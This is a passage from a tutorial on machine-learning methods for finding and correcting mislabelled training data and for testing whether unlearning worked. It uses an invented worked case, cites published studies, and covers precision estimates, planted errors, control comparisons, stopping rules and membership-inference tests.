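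In the first sample she should find about 32 errors, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 24–42% for the precision. The second should contain only about 10 errors, 8 of them flagged, so she would estimate the recall at 80%, with an interval of 49–94%. Checking 2,000 photographs instead would narrow that interval to about 65–90%. If she wrote down what counts as rare before she started, she should also find about 40 rare photographs in the random 500, 15 of them flagged.

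The proxy has failed if its precision is close to the 2% she would get by picking at random. Low recall means that it misses most of the wrong labels. If it flags rare photographs nearly as often as mislabelled ones, she can't use it without checking each photograph it flags.

Precision varies widely between datasets. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, flagged labels in ten well-known datasets with confident learning, a method that compares each label with the predictions of a model that did not train on that example. Five people then checked each flagged label. On average 51% were wrong, but the figure was 15% for handwritten digits, 20% for CIFAR-10, 54% for ImageNet and 90% for a set of sound clips. *Wake Vision* (2024) reports that only 12–16% of the labels the same method flagged in its dataset for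 very small devices were real errors, and the dataset's creators gave up on cleaning the much larger training set this way.

The false alarms included a view of a runway from inside a cockpit, correctly labelled as an aeroplane. Northcutt and colleagues mostly checked only flagged examples, so their estimate that 3.3% of test labels are wrong is a lower bound and does not measure recall.

The checkers can also introduce errors. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, asked people to classify objects in photographs, with and without a suggested answer. For kitchen objects, the suggestion raised the share of people choosing that answer by 16.8 percentage points on average, but it had no such effect for one set of street scenes. The developer should therefore hide both the existing label and the model's guess, and mix flagged photographs with others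 so that the checkers can't tell which were flagged.

### Deleting, relabelling or down-weighting

The same 500 flagged photographs lead to very different training sets, depending on what the developer does with them.

| Action | Wrong labels left | Rare correct examples left |
|---|---|---|
| Delete all 500 | 40 | 500 |
| Check all 500 and correct the errors | 40 | 800 |
| Give each the model's favourite other label | At least 380 | 500 |
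| Reduce each one's weight to a fifth | Equivalent to 72 | Equivalent to 560 |

The third row is the worst because it replaces 340 correct flagged labels with wrong ones. In the last row, the 160 flagged wrong labels count as 32 because each has a fifth of its usual weight, while the 40 unflagged wrong labels still count in full. But a large network that trains for long enough may memorise a wrong label even at a fifth of the weight, so down-weighting can achieve less than the table suggests.

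Checking all 500 by hand is clearly the best choice, since it takes a few hours and loses no rare photographs. If she had 500,000 suspects, she would have to choose between deleting and down-weighting them, and the share of rare examples among them would matter much more. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) point out in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* that deleting suspects can help even when detection is imperfect, because wrong labels often do more harm than the lost data would do good. As a compromise, they mention discarding only the suspicious labels and keeping the photographs for training methods that need no labels.

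Some wrong labels have no obvious replacement. Northcutt and colleagues confirmed 2,916 label errors in ImageNet, but most of the checkers agreed on the suggested alternative for only 1,428 of them. In another 597, both labels applied. If her checkers can't settle on a label for a photograph, the developer can delete it, which removes far less data than deleting all 500.

### Planted errors and invented facts

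Natural errors are rare, so measuring the proxy's recall on a random sample takes a lot of checking. The developer can get a quicker estimate by planting errors. She makes a copy of the data, changes 100 labels, trains a model on the copy and counts how many of the 100 the proxy flags. If it misses most of them, she should look for another proxy. Finding most of them is much weaker evidence that the proxy works, because natural errors are usually harder to find.

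Pickler and colleagues measured this difference with the method that did best overall in their tests. It averages the model's probabilities over training and calculates the margin from the averages. They flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, so the percentage of wrong labels they missed equals the percentage of flagged labels that were correct.

| Dataset | Source of the wrong labels | Share of labels wrong | Errors missed |
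|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Planted, any other class | 20% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Planted, any other class | 50% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Human annotators | 9% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Human annotators, worse labels | 40% | 12.6% |
| Clothing | Natural | 38% | 28.4% |
| Food | Natural | 19% | 35.1% |

The method missed about twice as many human errors as planted ones when roughly half the labels were wrong, and the gap was wider when fewer labels were wrong. The clothing and food photographs differ from CIFAR-10 in other ways, so the source of the errors doesn't explain all of the difference in those rows.

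Planted errors can make a poor method look as good as a better one. On CIFAR-100, with 20% of the labels changed to random other classes, the margin missed 9.5% of the errors and the average confidence in the labelled answer missed 9.8%. When the wrong label for each class was instead always the same other class, the margin missed 17.7% and confidence missed 41.4%. Average confidence is a good substitute for the memorisation score, but this result makes it a risky choice for finding systematic mistakes.

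The planted errors should therefore resemble the mistakes that the developer expects. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) uses labels produced by combining simple rules, which go wrong where the rules disagree or do not apply, and describes these errors as closer to real ones than random changes are. The developer should also match the types of error she expects. When Penquitt and colleagues re-annotated COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes, they found 16,219 unlabelled objects and 7,736 badly placed outlines, but only 254 wrong classes, so a test that planted only wrong classes would have represented very few of the errors they found.

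They also found that ranking a model's extra detections by its confidence beat three purpose-built methods on these real errors. On COCO, ranking by confidence had a precision of 38% and a recall of 51%, compared with 14% and 31% for a method based on the model's error.

The developer can train a language model on invented facts, which it can't have learned anywhere else. Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, trained small models on biographies of 10,000 invented people, with some people's biographies appearing ten times as often as others'. Facts from the frequent biographies were harder to remove. So an invented fact that appears only a few times is easier to remove than a real one that appears on thousands of websites. The developer should include invented facts at several frequencies and in varied wording.

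### Controls during the removal

A better score after a removal does not show that the proxy identified the right material to remove. To check this, the developer needs three comparisons, all with the same settings and each with several training runs.

- **A random removal of equal size.** A random 500 photographs would contain about 10 wrong labels, 40 rare examples and 450 typical ones. If deleting them helps as much as deleting the hardest 500, the ranking has added nothing.
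- **The reversed intervention.** She removes what the proxy recommends keeping, such as the easiest 500 photographs, much as Zhou and colleagues reset the early layers instead of the later ones. If this works just as well, the benefit has another cause.
- **A baseline with equal compute.** She trains the original model for as many extra steps as the removal and any retraining took. If that brings the same improvement, the removal was unnecessary.

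*Sexism Detection on a Data Diet* (2024) shows why the random control matters. In its experiments on detecting sexist text, removing the hardest 5–25% of training examples, ranked by EL2N score, gave results close to those of random removal, on text from the same source and from elsewhere. Without the control, a classifier that still worked after losing a quarter of its data might have looked like evidence that the lost quarter was bad.

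In the worked case, suppose the original model classifies 90.0% of the test photographs correctly. A model trained on the corrected labels, with ten extra passes through the data, classifies 92.0% correctly. With ten extra passes on the uncorrected data, the figure is 90.4%. The corrections then account for at most 1.6 points of the 2.0-point improvement.

The developer should also put equal effort into choosing settings for the removal and the control. If she tries 50 versions of the removal and one of the control, the best of the 50 will probably beat the control even if the proxy is useless.

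### When to stop

Zhou and colleagues describe a "Goldilocks zone" of forgetting. If a network forgets too little, retraining returns it to its previous solution, and if it forgets too much, it can't build on earlier rounds. They don't specify where this zone lies, so the developer has to find it by measuring both the target and the damage as she goes.

A stopping rule therefore needs a level for the target, a limit on the damage and a maximum number of steps. If the developer reaches the damage limit first, she should stop and count the removal as a failure, because otherwise she will be tempted to move the limit.

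Removing more is not always better, even for the target. On questions with two possible answers, a model with none of the relevant knowledge gets 50% right. If training lowers a model's score to 10%, anyone can still get 90% right by picking the opposite of each answer it gives.

Zhang and colleagues used an explicit stopping rule when they tried to remove 21 skills from a language model. They chose a learning rate at which the model forgot gradually, because a large enough rate makes a model forget anything, and stopped after 100 passes or as soon as test accuracy fell below 50%. They reported that same test accuracy as their result, so the many results of exactly 50% partly reflect the stopping rule. A developer should use one set of examples to decide when to stop and another to judge the result.

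The developer also needs a rule for when to stop reviewing flagged photographs. Suppose she decides to work down the ranking in batches of 100 and stop when a batch contains fewer than 10 errors. If the batches contain 60, 43, 30, 18 and 9 errors, she stops after 500 photographs.

### Matching the test to the goal

In a simple membership inference attack, the attacker classifies an example as training data if the model's error on it is below some threshold, since models usually have lower error on examples they trained on. To test an untraining method, the developer runs the attack on the forget set and on comparable examples that the model never trained on.

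Suppose that before the removal the attack flags 80% of the forget set and 30% of the outside examples as training data. After perfect untraining, it should flag about 30% of both. If the figure for the forget set drops to 5%, the removal has gone too far. The forgotten examples now have unusually high error, which an attacker can use to recognise them.

This test suits untraining, but a pass shows only that the attack used could not distinguish the two groups, and a stronger attack still might.

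For unlearning, passing a test on the forget set is weak evidence that the behaviour is gone, because the model may also have learned it from other examples. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that running the attack on those other examples could reveal this. They also question whether every method must meet all the criteria of a popular benchmark, which tests separately for recited text, remaining knowledge and leaks about whether an example was in the training data.

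| Goal | Suitable test | Misleading test |
|---|---|---|
| Untrain one person's records | Membership attack, compared with a retrained model | Whether the model gets every record wrong |
| Unlearn a behaviour | New examples of it, in other formats and wording | Membership attack on the forget set |
| Correct wrong labels | Accuracy on hand-checked test photographs | Agreement with the original test labels |

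The last row matters because test labels contain errors too. In Northcutt and colleagues' experiments, larger networks agreed with the wrong labels in test sets more often than smaller ones did, but did worse on the same examples once people had corrected the labels. A successful removal could therefore look like a drop in performance if the test labels are left uncorrected.

After testing for the target, the developer should test whatever the removal might have damaged, starting with rare groups. Of 2,000 test photographs, only about 160 would show rare animals. If the model gets 70% of those right, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points, so a loss of 3 points could easily go unnoticed. With 800 photographs of rare animals, the margin shrinks to about 3 points.

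If the model will be adapted to other tasks, the developer should also test it on a few other datasets. For a language model, the developer should test rare facts and arithmetic separately from general reasoning. Later-layer forgetting and the curvature edit both caused these kinds of damage, which the main scores did not show.

### When the tests disagree

In the experiment with invented biographies, Krishnan and colleagues trained the models away from the right answers to questions such as where a person works. They then tested each fact both by asking the question and by giving the model the beginning of a biography to complete.

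In a model with 20 million weights, the score on questions about employers fell below 20% for both frequent and rare biographies, so both removals had worked by that test. But the model still scored about 20 points higher on completing the frequent biographies than the rare ones. When the researchers instead trained the model to answer "I don't know", its completion score never fell below 98%. It had learned not to answer questions but still retained the facts. The gap between the two tests was wider in larger models.

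The same thing happened with real facts, such as the capitals of countries, in OLMo 7B. The researchers asked the model to write the answer, and separately to judge whether a given answer was true or false. For frequent facts, its true-or-false score stayed at 99% or above even when its written answers got much worse.

Tests of what the model should keep also gave conflicting results. The models got worse at writing answers to unrelated questions, but their scores hardly changed on two standard tests that only compare the probabilities of given options. A developer who relied on those two tests would have missed the damage.

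A low score also means little until the developer knows how well the model could have done. Zhang and colleagues use a forget ratio for questions with two options:

forget ratio = (accuracy before forgetting − accuracy after) / (accuracy before forgetting − ½)

If accuracy falls from 95% to 55%, the ratio is 0.40/0.45 = 0.89, which is nearly complete forgetting. If it falls from 56% to 55%, the ratio is only 0.17, although the final accuracy is the same.

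Their results varied in size as well as in spread. Final accuracy was 50% on several skills but still 86% on easy science questions. Many skills declined more when the model trained on random answers to a different task than when it trained on random answers to the task that tested the skill. The developer therefore can't infer from one successful removal that the method will work on the next target, or that it has left unrelated skills unaffected.

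Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activations. The probe worked about as well after forgetting as before, even for skills that had disappeared from the model's answers. This result matters more when anyone can download the weights, because a skill that a probe can find may be fairly easy to restore. If users can only read the model's answers, tests on those answers matter more.

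*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that removed content can also return after ordinary further training on harmless text, especially text with similar sentence structure. The developer should therefore repeat her tests after every update.

### A decision record

The developer should fill in every entry in the record down to the limits before the removal and leave those entries unchanged afterwards. Otherwise she can choose whichever test went well as the target, which is an example of Goodhart's law applied to her own evaluation. The record below is for the worked case, with invented results.

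| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The effect of wrong labels on how the model classifies new photographs |
| To keep | Accuracy on rare, correctly labelled animals |
| Task | Unlearning: the effect of all wrong labels should go, including those not yet found |
| Proxy | Difficulty, measured by the margin of the averaged probabilities |
| Evidence from samples | Precision 32% (24–42%); recall 80% (49–94%); about 37.5% of rare photographs flagged |
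| Planted errors | 78 of 100 flagged, each changed to the most similar class; probably optimistic for natural errors |
| Action | Check flagged photographs by hand and correct wrong labels; delete those with no agreed label; retrain |
| Rejected | Deleting all 500, which would lose 300 rare photographs; automatic relabelling, which would leave at least 380 wrong labels |
| Controls | Check a random 500 and the easiest 500 in the same way; train on the uncorrected data for equally long |
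| Stopping rule | Stop checking when a batch of 100 contains fewer than 10 errors |
| Limits | Improvement of at least 1 point over equally long training; loss of no more than 3 points on 800 rare test photographs |
| Errors found | 160 in the hardest 500, 11 in the random 500, none in the easiest 500 |
| Overall accuracy | 92.0%, compared with 90.4% for equally long training on the uncorrected data |
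| Accuracy on rare animals | 71%, compared with 70% before |
| Remaining problem | About 40 wrong labels, though the sample allows for anything from 10 to 170 |
| Decision | Accept the new model; repeat the tests after any further training |
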